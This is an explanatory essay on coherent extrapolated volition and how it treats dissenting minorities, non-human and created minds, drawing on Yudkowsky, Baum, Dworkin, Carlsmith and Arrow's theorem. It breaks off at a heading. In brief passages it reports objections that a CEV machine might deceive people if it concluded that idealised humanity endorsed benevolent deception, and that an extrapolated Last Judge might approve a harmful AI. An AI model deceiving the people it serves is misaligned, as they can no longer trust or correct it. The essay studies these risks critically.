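# Extending coherent extrapolated volition to dissenting minorities and other intelligent species

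## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes, and whom it counts

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that programmers should have the machine work out what human beings would jointly want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, and act only where those wishes agree. The programmers should not write their own moral principles into it. Philosophers call this kind of strategy indirect normativity, in which the designer specifies a way of finding the goal but not the goal itself. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV among the early versions of this strategy.

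The scheme raises two problems of fairness. Some people may still disagree with the rest even after the extra knowledge and thought, and the 2004 version extrapolates the wishes of living humans only. How serious each problem is depends on the details of the scheme.

### From a request to a volition

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

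This step is so short that people skip it and say that Fred wants box B, when strictly they have imagined a better-informed Fred and inferred what he would choose. But suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to program an AI. To answer it, he would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions that he cannot yet pose, and different educations would lead him to write different programs. Some of his present wishes are still relevant. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

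Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, to describe how far an extrapolation deserves trust. Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas shows spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, the conclusion would look obvious to him only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible.

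Yudkowsky thinks people should extrapolate one another's volitions only a short distance, because they are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions, so CEV may act against what Fred says today. Present disagreement therefore doesn't count as dissent in the sense that matters for CEV, and the hard case is a person whose extrapolated volition still differs from everyone else's.

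### The formula, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defines CEV in a single sentence, which he calls poetic and then explains piece by piece. The diamond case illustrates "our wish if we knew more." "Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and better. For example, a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simple one after another week's thought.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts others and somebody must stop him. This is a rationalisation, and Fred actually hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, and he rates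 this a medium-distance extrapolation. The next clause, "had grown up farther together", is included because people form their views in company, so the machine should model their influence on one another instead of asking what each person would become if she made her decisions alone.

The clause "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" refers to futures that depend on decisions humanity has not yet made. In those cases, the machine should keep options open and wait. The next clause, "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", refers to conflict between people. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the machine checks whether Fred wants a desire to count towards his volition before counting it. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

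### Coherence, and why "no" is easier than "yes"

In the 2004 essay, extrapolated volitions cohere when many of them strongly agree on a point, are neither muddled nor spread on it, and face no strong disagreement. Unlike a majority vote, this test counts strength and clarity as well as numbers. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

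Yudkowsky has reasons to expect extrapolation to produce some agreement. Many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation removes all of these. Hatreds also point in opposite directions and cancel out, whereas the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King extends to everybody and adds up. Some disagreement may still remain, and Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense. He says the machine must then fail visibly and safely rather than force an answer.

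That concession weakens a common objection. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) places CEV among the views that hold there is a coherent underlying set of values to be discovered, and *Positive Alignment* likewise does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. A CEV machine that found no such coherence would stop. The concession does not answer the first paper's other objection, that CEV gives the idealised wish precedence over people's actual values whether or not anybody can ever reach that wish.

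Yudkowsky calls the machine's action on behalf of coherent wishes its influence, and he sets different standards for different kinds. Steering humanity into a narrow range of futures requires a great deal of consensus, but keeping humanity out of a narrow range requires much less. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "do not do that". In his example, there is an 80 per cent probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would set a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody now could follow. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. People can sensibly heed a warning of predictable regret even from a self they do not understand, but they should hold that self's positive instructions to a much higher standard.

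This unevenness is the design's main protection for minorities, because a small group with firm objections can block a plan far more easily than it can impose one. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry on the online reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky concludes that the machine should leave things alone where volitions fail to cohere. For example, it would stop a rogue system from turning people into paperclips but would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

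### A first procedure that may replace itself

Yudkowsky proposes CEV as an initial dynamic, the first procedure the programmers install, rather than as a permanent government. It determines what humanity would like to run next, which could be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature or an orderly shutdown. The programmers therefore need not get everything right, but their starting point must be good enough to answer very complex questions. This is also why he does not begin by giving each person her own wish. A collective procedure can later switch to individual wishes, but a procedure built from separate wishes has no way to revise the rules between them.

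The power of replacement disadvantages dissenters, and Yudkowsky noticed part of this problem within two days of writing the essay. If every change to the rules needs near-unanimity, the programmers' first guess stays in force through inertia. He concluded that a strong enough win might have to mean rewriting the initial dynamic outright, without compromise with the losing side. He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics", features of a pleasant world to live in that the initial dynamic might contain only if they did not obstruct later improvement. The bias towards "no" is thus weaker than the cheesecake example suggests, since a large enough bloc could remove it. One remaining check would be a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it. Yudkowsky left open whether the scheme needs one.

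Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for a first powerful AI. On Arbital he reserves it for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a machine with a very complicated target, and says that the first system should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job. CEV involves an open-ended mission and a recursive goal, and even a phrase such as "know more" seems to carry values of its own. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, also by Yudkowsky, describes the complexity of CEV as "far out of reach for our first try". *Position* (2026) objects to the target itself. CEV's standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, so using it requires solving the whole extrapolation problem, and a machine that concluded that idealised humanity endorses some benevolent deception would deceive.

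On Arbital, CEV's remaining role is as a goal that people who disagree about much else can accept in advance for a later machine. They can hardly accept it without knowing whom it consults and how it treats those who lose, so the question of fairness arises before the machine is built.

### Three choices that the machine cannot make

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) observes that CEV has the structure of what economists call social choice, the derivation of a group decision from individual views. Any such process requires decisions about standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). CEV gives standing to living humans, measures their views by extrapolation and aggregates them by coherence.

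Baum argues that the machine's makers cannot simply leave these decisions to it, even though it will be cleverer than they are, because a process can consider who should belong to it only by consulting those who already do. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Likewise, a machine that asks people which method of measuring or combining views is best must already be using some method to measure and combine their answers.

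The choices also have large effects. Deciding whether children and future generations have standing matters because about a quarter of living people are under fifteen, and future generations could far outnumber the present one. To show the effect of measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh present against future gains and losses. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing, and much of the variation seemed to come from how the studies were done. Extrapolation also requires choices of method. Yudkowsky prefers extrapolating people as they grow up together to extrapolating them as they reflect alone, but Baum points out that groups are prone to groupthink and that people working alone wrote much of the best moral philosophy.

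Aggregation has a difficulty that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Let three people rank three options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option then loses to another in a majority vote. Counting strength of preference, as CEV does, can resolve this, but it requires a way to compare strength between minds, and it has trouble with values that people refuse to trade at all. If one person holds that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another that nobody may ever restrict how a person drives, a machine could measure two infinitely strong, opposing preferences.

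Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He writes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting points may lead to different stable results. He accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. This reply is reasonable for those included in the starting point, but a being left out of it has less reason to expect that the result will be good for it.

### Losing the vote and having none

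In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky extrapolates the volition of the billions of humans then alive, and leaves it to their majority volition to decide in a later round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The Arbital entry also counts only living humans, explicitly including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, and excludes the dead, other mammals and aliens. One argument for this boundary is that it is simple and includes everyone who could now object. A commenter on the entry disputes that it is obvious, because a rich woman might want weight in proportion to present influence, and a traditionalist might want equal weight for everyone who has ever lived. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, remarks that CEV avoids specifying values directly but does specify whose values count.

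A woman in the extrapolation base may have a volition that, fully extrapolated, opposes what nearly everyone else's supports. The machine models her, corrects her errors and gives her objection its due strength. Her objection lowers the plan's coherence, perhaps almost enough to stop it, but the plan still goes ahead. Nobody has to tell her that she is wrong, because Yudkowsky says that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. Her complaint is about how volitions are combined, and she can ask for more weight, a veto, or some protections that no majority may override.

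Unlike dissenting humans, chimpanzees and aliens have no volition extrapolated for them, so their objections have no weight, however strong they are. A better aggregation rule cannot help, because it combines only the volitions it is given. Moret argues that the interests of excluded beings count only as far as those included would come to care about them. He compares this to a CEV of only the head of one AI company, or only men, under which everyone else would depend on the goodwill of those included.

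The remedies for the two grievances can conflict. Baum notes that AIs given standing could be copied in such numbers that they would outvote humanity, but that excluding them merely to avoid losing would arguably resemble apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. Even people already in the base could lose their place, since Yudkowsky allows that 80 per cent of humanity, voting as one bloc, might use its win to remove the other 20 per cent.

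## A selfish majority and a dissenting minority

The bloc of 80 per cent that might remove everyone else comes from a scenario that Yudkowsky raised against his own proposal. He asks what would happen if only 20 per cent of humanity cared about kindness or fairness after extrapolation. A minority of that size could account for all the famous examples of human goodness, so those examples do not rule the scenario out. The other 80 per cent, whom he calls "bastard volitions", would be too selfish to vote for anything that harmed themselves. But they might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious minds and torturing them. The rule would pass because voters who do not care about fairness would lose nothing by it.

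The victims in this scenario are the created minds, not the dissenters. These minds do not yet exist when the machine extrapolates humanity, so they have no volition for it to count, and the 20 per cent are their only advocates. The dissenters could keep their freedom and live well under the rule, so guaranteeing that freedom would not answer their objection. Yudkowsky suggests that the 80 per cent could also vote to make the 20 per cent grow up selfish, which would end the disagreement.

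He doubts that most people are like this, because the wish to be a better person seems universal across cultures, but he admits that this is only an intuition. He also argues that anyone who calls the rest of humanity rotten must be comparing it with a better standard, and that this standard came from a human mind, so extrapolation can find it there. This shows that the person complaining has the standard, but not that most other people do. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on how far people's moral views will come to agree, gives some reason for doubt. It grants that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, and that many moral quarrels are about facts, but still expects only very limited convergence. The selfish 80 per cent could agree on health, wealth and autonomy for every voter and still permit the torture.

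### When a strong minority beats a weak majority

The natural defence against a selfish majority seems to be Yudkowsky's rule that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent may counter a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. He gives no formula. In the simplest version, the machine would multiply the number of people on each side by the average strength of their preference. Ten per cent would then defeat 60 per cent if they felt more than six times as strongly, and 20 per cent would defeat 80 per cent if they felt more than four times as strongly. The threshold would be lower if the majority's preference were muddled, or if objections counted more than support, as Yudkowsky wants.

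The 20 per cent should therefore win if most of the 80 per cent have no wish to torture anybody and merely see no reason to forbid it. Arbital describes a harder case, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would accept a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves, provided that they themselves were among the owners. They would enjoy being personal "God-Emperors" so much that their wishes would outweigh even a strong objection from the rest. Under the simple formula, the objectors would win only if they felt more than nine times as strongly, and the case assumes that they do not. The formula does not count the slaves' own wishes, so the number of slaves does not affect the result.

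The rule also leaves open which side needs coherence. The torture rule is a permission, so if the machine leaves things alone wherever volitions fail to cohere, the 20 per cent must win enough agreement for a ban, while the 80 per cent need only block it. Yudkowsky asks for less consensus to prevent something than to bring something about, which helps the minority because a ban on torture is preventive. But he also wants opposition to break coherence easily, and four fifths of humanity would oppose the ban. He does not say which consideration should prevail. The rule might also no longer be in force by then, since a strong enough win could already have rewritten the initial dynamic.

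Despite these gaps, a scheme that ignores strength of feeling does worse. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote of extrapolated humans. Suppose that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The AI would do so, however little the majority cared. The paper points out that this rarely happens in ordinary politics because persecution is dangerous, and a majority that barely cares will not risk a civil war for it. A sufficiently powerful machine would remove that danger. The selfish 80 per cent can likewise pass their rule without fearing what the 20 per cent might do.

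### Why Yudkowsky refused a bill of rights

The programmers could try to prevent this by writing in protections that no majority may remove. When a reader said that the 80/20 case made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who perceive it, because nobody has recorded it anywhere else. If most of extrapolated humanity does not perceive it, the majority may win. He also says that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He expects whatever humanity chooses to replace CEV to contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that permanently binds every later system. This expectation is least reliable in the case that worried the reader, because a majority willing to permit torture is unlikely to include a right against it.

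His main reason, though, is that programmers who write rights into an AI are taking over the world, and he supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda. When people asked him what would happen if terrorists wrote an AI, he thought they would most likely fail at the technical problem, as well-meaning academics would, and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. But he then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to solve the technical problem and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women, but they also dread ruining the future of Islam through an error they cannot see.

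Yudkowsky imagines one of the terrorists proposing a test, which is to ask what they could say to stop even an atheistic American Jew from ruining the future if he were writing the superintelligence. He would ignore them if they told him to implement the Qur'an. They would need advice general enough for him to accept, and their best argument for it would be that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the programmer not to trust his present self, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world, since they could not persuade him to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky then takes this advice himself, and says that the terrorists would sharply advise him against writing a bill of rights if he started one.

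The argument is good against rules that favour a particular creed, but weaker against protections that both sides would want before they knew which of them would win. The imagined terrorists worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they have a reason to want a rule that no majority may strip a minority of its vote. The American has the same reason. Yudkowsky tests advice by deleting the adviser's name before reading it, and this rule would pass that test. A right for created minds is harder to justify this way, because neither side expects to become a created mind. Its supporters would have to rely on both sides caring about strangers, which the selfish majority does not do.

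Yudkowsky also says that he would refuse to help people get some things even if they wanted them coherently, and that a CEV should refuse too. He allows the programmers to abandon an unacceptable result and try again with a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation drawn from the nicest 1 per cent of people. He suggests they should have about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He would regard sixteen tries, or four bits, as a sign of incompetence.

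So the programmers are not allowed to write the rule "nobody may torture created minds", but they are allowed to reject a future that permits such torture and start again with kinder people. Rejecting that future is still a judgement about what the future should contain, and a less precise one than the rule. Yudkowsky's fear of error is still a fair objection to any particular wording, because a badly drafted right could forbid something harmless for a very long time. But leaving out a right that was needed could also do permanent harm, since changing the rules later would not help the minds that people had already tortured.

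### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky distinguishes rejecting a future from designing one: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The Last Judge would hold the off switch. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would answer only 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that a rejection gives the programmers no information they could use to adjust the result to their taste.

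The judge's task is hard because a good future would also shock people. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led there. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who inspect their own CEV and are horrified that nobody in the future dies gloriously in battle. But if they do not look, they may miss a technical fault that turns their world into paperclips. Looking is also dangerous because a simulated future might contain ideas that can take over the mind of anyone who studies it.

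Such a person gives a dissenting minority only limited protection. She might well stop a future full of tortured minds, but she would see it alongside the best justifications that extrapolated humanity could produce, and Yudkowsky admits that he would not expect to answer ten dilemmas of this kind correctly. She also cannot amend a future, only accept or reject it as a whole, which suits catastrophes better than the lesser harms behind many minority complaints. If a future cures every disease but treats 5 per cent of people unjustly, she can help the 5 per cent only by rejecting the cures as well.

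*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines a variant in which the machine extrapolates the judge too. Suppose that the programmers choose a man called Steve but misunderstand what a human mind is, so the procedure extrapolates something that only resembles him. The resulting mind understands the mistake. Because it did not come from a human, it feels that it has no business vetoing a human project, and it approves an AI with a harmful goal. A veto for the real Steve would not help, because he does not understand what is wrong with the goal and would have refused to join the project if he had. The paper adds that an ordinary outsider, Bill, has even less protection, because nobody extrapolated him for the job. A judge who catches technical faults might leave Bill worse off by helping the builders complete a machine whose goals are bad for him. The 2004 proposal does not call for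 an extrapolated judge, but Arbital later gave an extrapolated group the power to approve or reject.

### A vote for the people who built it

The Arbital entry offers a three-stage check to address the problem of the selfish 90 per cent. It assumes that the people who built, paid for or permitted the machine belong to the minority that the result would appal. Those people might have given up control out of fairness to everyone, but the artificial people whom the majority would hurt also have a claim to fairness. The minority also doesn't owe the majority anything for its support, because in this scenario the majority gave none.

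1. The machine works out everyone's CEV as though nobody would check it. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the machine deletes the worry, so that the check cannot influence the result in advance.
2. The machine then works out the CEV of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed. This group may approve or reject everyone's CEV but may not correct it. The machine removes any thought that a later stage might suit the contributors better, because it wants to know only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they approve, it runs everyone's CEV.
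3. If they reject it, the machine starts again with all living humans but discards the parts of their extrapolated decision-making that, given unchecked power, would disregard other people's volitions and welfare. The contributors vote on this fallback in the same way. If they reject it too, the machine shuts down safely and its builders think again.

Yudkowsky intends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, demands a vote for the version of herself that would trample on everyone else if it could. The builders can reply that they tried including it first. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, Alice cannot fairly complain when they unilaterally leave that part of her out. If she says that fairness obliges them to run a machine whose results they would hate, they can answer that nobody may turn the builders' own power against them.

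This is a considerable change from 2004, when Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people. He said it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and he called it taking over the world by proxy if programmers chose the criteria. The fallback applies one such criterion, although a narrow one, and only after everyone's CEV has failed.

Whether the check protects minorities depends on who the contributors are. If they share the minority's objection, they reject the first result and the fallback removes the selfish parts of the majority. But if they side with the selfish 90 per cent, they approve everyone's CEV at the first vote, and the fallback that would have helped the appalled 10 per cent never runs. A dissenting group among the contributors may also lose when the machine combines their volitions, and those who gave more money or work count for more. The check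 therefore mainly guarantees that the contributors will not regret what they built, and other minorities benefit when the contributors happen to agree with them.

The fallback would protect outsiders better than the vote does, because it removes a kind of motive no matter who has it or how many people share it. Whether it succeeds depends on who counts as "others". A majority might respect every other human being but enslave the minds they create and care nothing for them. If "others" means living humans, these people pass the filter and the slavery continues. If it includes possible artificial minds, the programmers have already decided that such minds matter, which is part of what they hoped to leave to the extrapolation. A majority of zealots who care intensely about everyone's welfare, but would impose their own idea of it, might also pass.

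*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues more generally that an ordinary person has no meaningful influence over what such an AI comes to want for him in particular. The three-stage check does not give him this influence. Having it could protect a dissenter whom the majority wanted to hurt. But the 20 per cent in Yudkowsky's scenario object to what the majority would do to the created minds, which would need the safeguard themselves.

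### Whether an idealised self can consent for a living one

In all these cases, the dissenter's extrapolated volition agrees with her. But a dissenter may also object to a plan that her own extrapolated volition supports, and the machine would then count her in favour. Yudkowsky begins his defence of this with an example in which Fred asks a genie for a dangerous wish and, when it tries to warn him, tells it to stop answering back and obey. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred by granting the wish and shooting him. The example shows that obeying people can be a poor way to help them, but it does not yet show that a wiser, extrapolated Fred has consented on behalf of the real one.

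In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains why such consent carries so little weight. He was writing about John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Dworkin grants that people might choose these principles, but asks why that should bind anybody now. He says a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", whereas an actual contract gives a reason to hold someone to its terms even if she misjudged her own interests when she signed.

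In his first example, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. If someone had suggested it before the game, he would certainly have agreed to throw in any hand played with a short deck. But the reason to enforce that rule is that it is fair and sensible, and his hypothetical agreement only draws attention to this. In another example, a man who would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

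CEV avoids the problem with the painting because it relies on what people would choose if they knew more. The man who knows what his painting is worth is closer to his extrapolated self than the man who would have sold it. The poker example is harder to answer, because if a plan is fair, the machine can act for that reason, and a woman's hypothetical agreement is at best evidence that the reason is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* still lists the binding force of hypothetical agreements among the important issues in the field, though it says that no prominent theorist would settle questions of legitimacy by surveying people's actual attitudes.

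Dworkin allows one kind of exception: a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because he was already inclined that way. Yudkowsky's short-distance volitions, such as Fred's for the box with the diamond, resemble this case. A woman who is awake, has heard the proposal and says no is in a different position, especially if she would change her mind only after decades of growth, because her hypothetical consent is based on what someone she has not yet become would want.

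Yudkowsky thinks a CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. This leaves the dissenter worse off in one respect than the reluctant poker player, who can at least hear why the rule is fair and reply to it, while she may see only that the machine has acted against her. In CEV's favour, Yudkowsky expects it to turn into direct voting as people become wiser and their decisions come closer to their volitions. Present decisions already count for something in an extrapolation.

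According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would recommend to her as she is. The philosopher David Sobel objects that such an adviser might find the actual person's life so inferior to its own that it would recommend death. In response, a reader's comment on the Arbital entry proposes giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her as misinformed, but not as hopeless. This keeps the adviser closer to her, but it also removes some of the insight that made its advice worth having.

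### Different idealisations, different minorities

There may also be no single idealised self to consult. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that nobody can forever aim to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions. He contrasts humans with a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same. Human values are a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs, with no such place to check. On the view Carlsmith examines, a person's true values are whatever the idealisation produces, so she cannot test the procedure by asking whether it preserved her values.

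Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complicated patterns of light reflected from tiny machines. It cannot explain why, except by a vague comparison with happiness, and it says that creating a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or has simply become alien to him. In a more ordinary case, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards would think it had opened her eyes. If values have no standard outside the procedure, nothing independent can settle which view is right.

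If the programmers include the novel in the extrapolation, some of the kind 20 per cent may join the selfish 80 per cent. If they leave it out, or include a book with the opposite effect, the majority may shrink or disappear. The size of the selfish majority in Yudkowsky's scenario therefore depends partly on how the machine idealises people. The Arbital version tries to rule this out by stipulating that any reasonable extrapolation would leave 90 per cent selfish, but a real project would not know that in advance.

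Yudkowsky's remarks about searching for coherence make the choice more worrying for dissenters. He would accept a machine that extrapolated people further to find coherence among their medium-distance wishes and, if that failed, tried one alternative order of evaluation. The search may test only a few possibilities, must settle for an adequate result, and must fail if it finds no coherence. A Last Judge would check the answer. Even so, a search for coherence favors procedures under which disagreement disappears, whether because the dissenters have learned something or because the procedure has worn down what made them different.

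Requiring each extrapolated person to approve the procedure would not solve this. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes Dave, a possible result of extrapolating a person called Steve. Dave approves of any procedure that produces Dave, so the requirement favours minds like his. Steve might be extrapolated into Dave because every more faithful version of Steve would object to this bias and so fail the test. Dave would be content, and the present Steve may not understand the problem well enough to protest.

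In another essay, Carlsmith describes how thinking about AI risk tends to lead people to distrust more and more agents, including humans, to shape the universe by the values they would hold on reflection. The three-stage check turns some of that distrust into a procedure. But the nurse outside the project can distrust the contributors for the same reasons, and if no idealisation is privileged, the contributors cannot show her that she should trust theirs.

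Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority over a person only if she chooses to give it to them. Yudkowsky hopes that people will agree on CEV before anyone knows its results, and such an agreement could meet this condition for some of them. A woman who accepted the scheme in advance would have made an actual agreement, and on Dworkin's account that is a reason to hold her to it even if she later finds herself in the 20 per cent. This reason does not apply to anyone who was never asked, such as the small children in the extrapolation base.

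## Three groups whose settled values conflict

Suppose everybody accepts one way of idealising people, and the machine has finished applying it. Humanity still falls into three equal groups that disagree about the other planets of the solar system. The preservers want to leave the planets untouched (option x), the settlers want people to live on them (y), and the makers want to give them to new kinds of minds (z). The makers would rather keep the planets empty than let people settle them, because an empty planet can still be given to new minds later.

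| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservers | x | y | z |
| Settlers | y | z | x |
| Makers | z | x | y |

This is Condorcet's cycle again, with blocs of billions of people in place of his three voters. Two thirds of humanity prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The result then depends on the order in which the machine compares the options, so whoever programs that order chooses what happens to the planets. If the machine compares x with y and puts the winner against z, it ends with z. If it starts with y and z, it ends with x, and if it starts with x and z, it ends with y.

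CEV's coherence test avoids the cycle, because a third of humanity strongly opposes each option and the machine would therefore leave the matter alone. But doing so still favours one of the groups. If the machine lets people do as they like, the settlers can move in, which is the makers' worst outcome. If it stops the settlers, it imposes the preservers' first choice.

### Arrow's theorem and the condition CEV gives up

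The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have similar trouble. He considered every rule that takes people's rankings of some options and returns a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
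- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

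The rankings of the preservers, settlers and makers are enough to show why. A set of people is decisive if the group ranking always follows them when they all prefer one option to another. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive set of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose one part has the preservers' ranking, the other has the settlers' ranking, and everyone outside the set has the makers' ranking. Both parts prefer y to z, so the group ranking must put y above z. If it also puts y above x, it follows the part with the settlers' ranking against everyone else. If it does not, then x is at least level with y and so above z, and the group ranking follows the part with the preservers' ranking against everyone else. Arrow's other conditions imply that a part that prevails in this way on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. Repeating the step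 shrinks the decisive set until it contains one person, who is a dictator.

CEV avoids the theorem by giving up the complete ranking. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) similarly recommend that AI systems in general follow the comparisons on which society agrees, such as that saving lives is desirable, and accept that many other pairs of options have no social ranking. They add that requiring only near-universal agreement would settle more comparisons than requiring unanimity.

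Relaxing the unanimity requirement can bring the cycle back. With ten equal groups and ten options, every group might rank the options in the same circular order but start from a different one. Ninety per cent of people would then prefer the first option to the second, 90 per cent would prefer the second to the third, and so on until 90 per cent preferred the tenth to the first. With a hundred groups and a hundred options, the figure is 99 per cent. A threshold short of unanimity reliably prevents cycles only if there are few options or people's rankings don't rotate in this way, and a superintelligence would have many options to consider.

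Unanimity avoids cycles but gives everyone a veto. More generally, a rule can meet Arrow's other conditions if it allows ties that do not carry over, so that x ties with y and y ties with z, yet x beats z. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard found that every such rule creates an oligarchy, whose members can impose any change they all want and can each block any change they oppose. If the oligarchy includes everybody, one objector can stop anything, while a smaller oligarchy leaves the people outside it unprotected when its members agree.

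Extrapolation might also make some combinations of rankings impossible, so the rule would not have to handle them. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people produces no cycle if the options can be placed on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The median voter's favourite then wins. The preservers, settlers and makers do not fit this pattern, because the middle option on such a line is nobody's worst, but each of their options is some group's worst. Suppose, though, that the makers had misjudged the settlers, who would gladly make room for new minds. Extrapolation would correct this mistake and move y from the bottom of the makers' ranking to the middle, and y would then beat both x and z by two to one.

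The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves real groups towards rankings of this kind, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's clause about growing up farther together. Such convergence would not be enough if people judged the futures in several respects, such as population and freedom. List proves another impossibility theorem for preferences of this sort in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*. Even when people's rankings within each respect are of this kind, one respect may dominate all the others.

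Dropping independence permits rules such as the Borda count, which gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose two of three voters rank B first and A second, while the other ranks A first and B second, and all three rank C and D below them. With four points for a first place and one for a last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the voter who prefers A moves B to the bottom of his list, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though no one's preference between A and B has changed. Lying voters would not be a problem for a machine that reads volitions directly, but its choice between A and B would still depend on where people rank C and D, and so on which other options are included.

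### Adding up what people want

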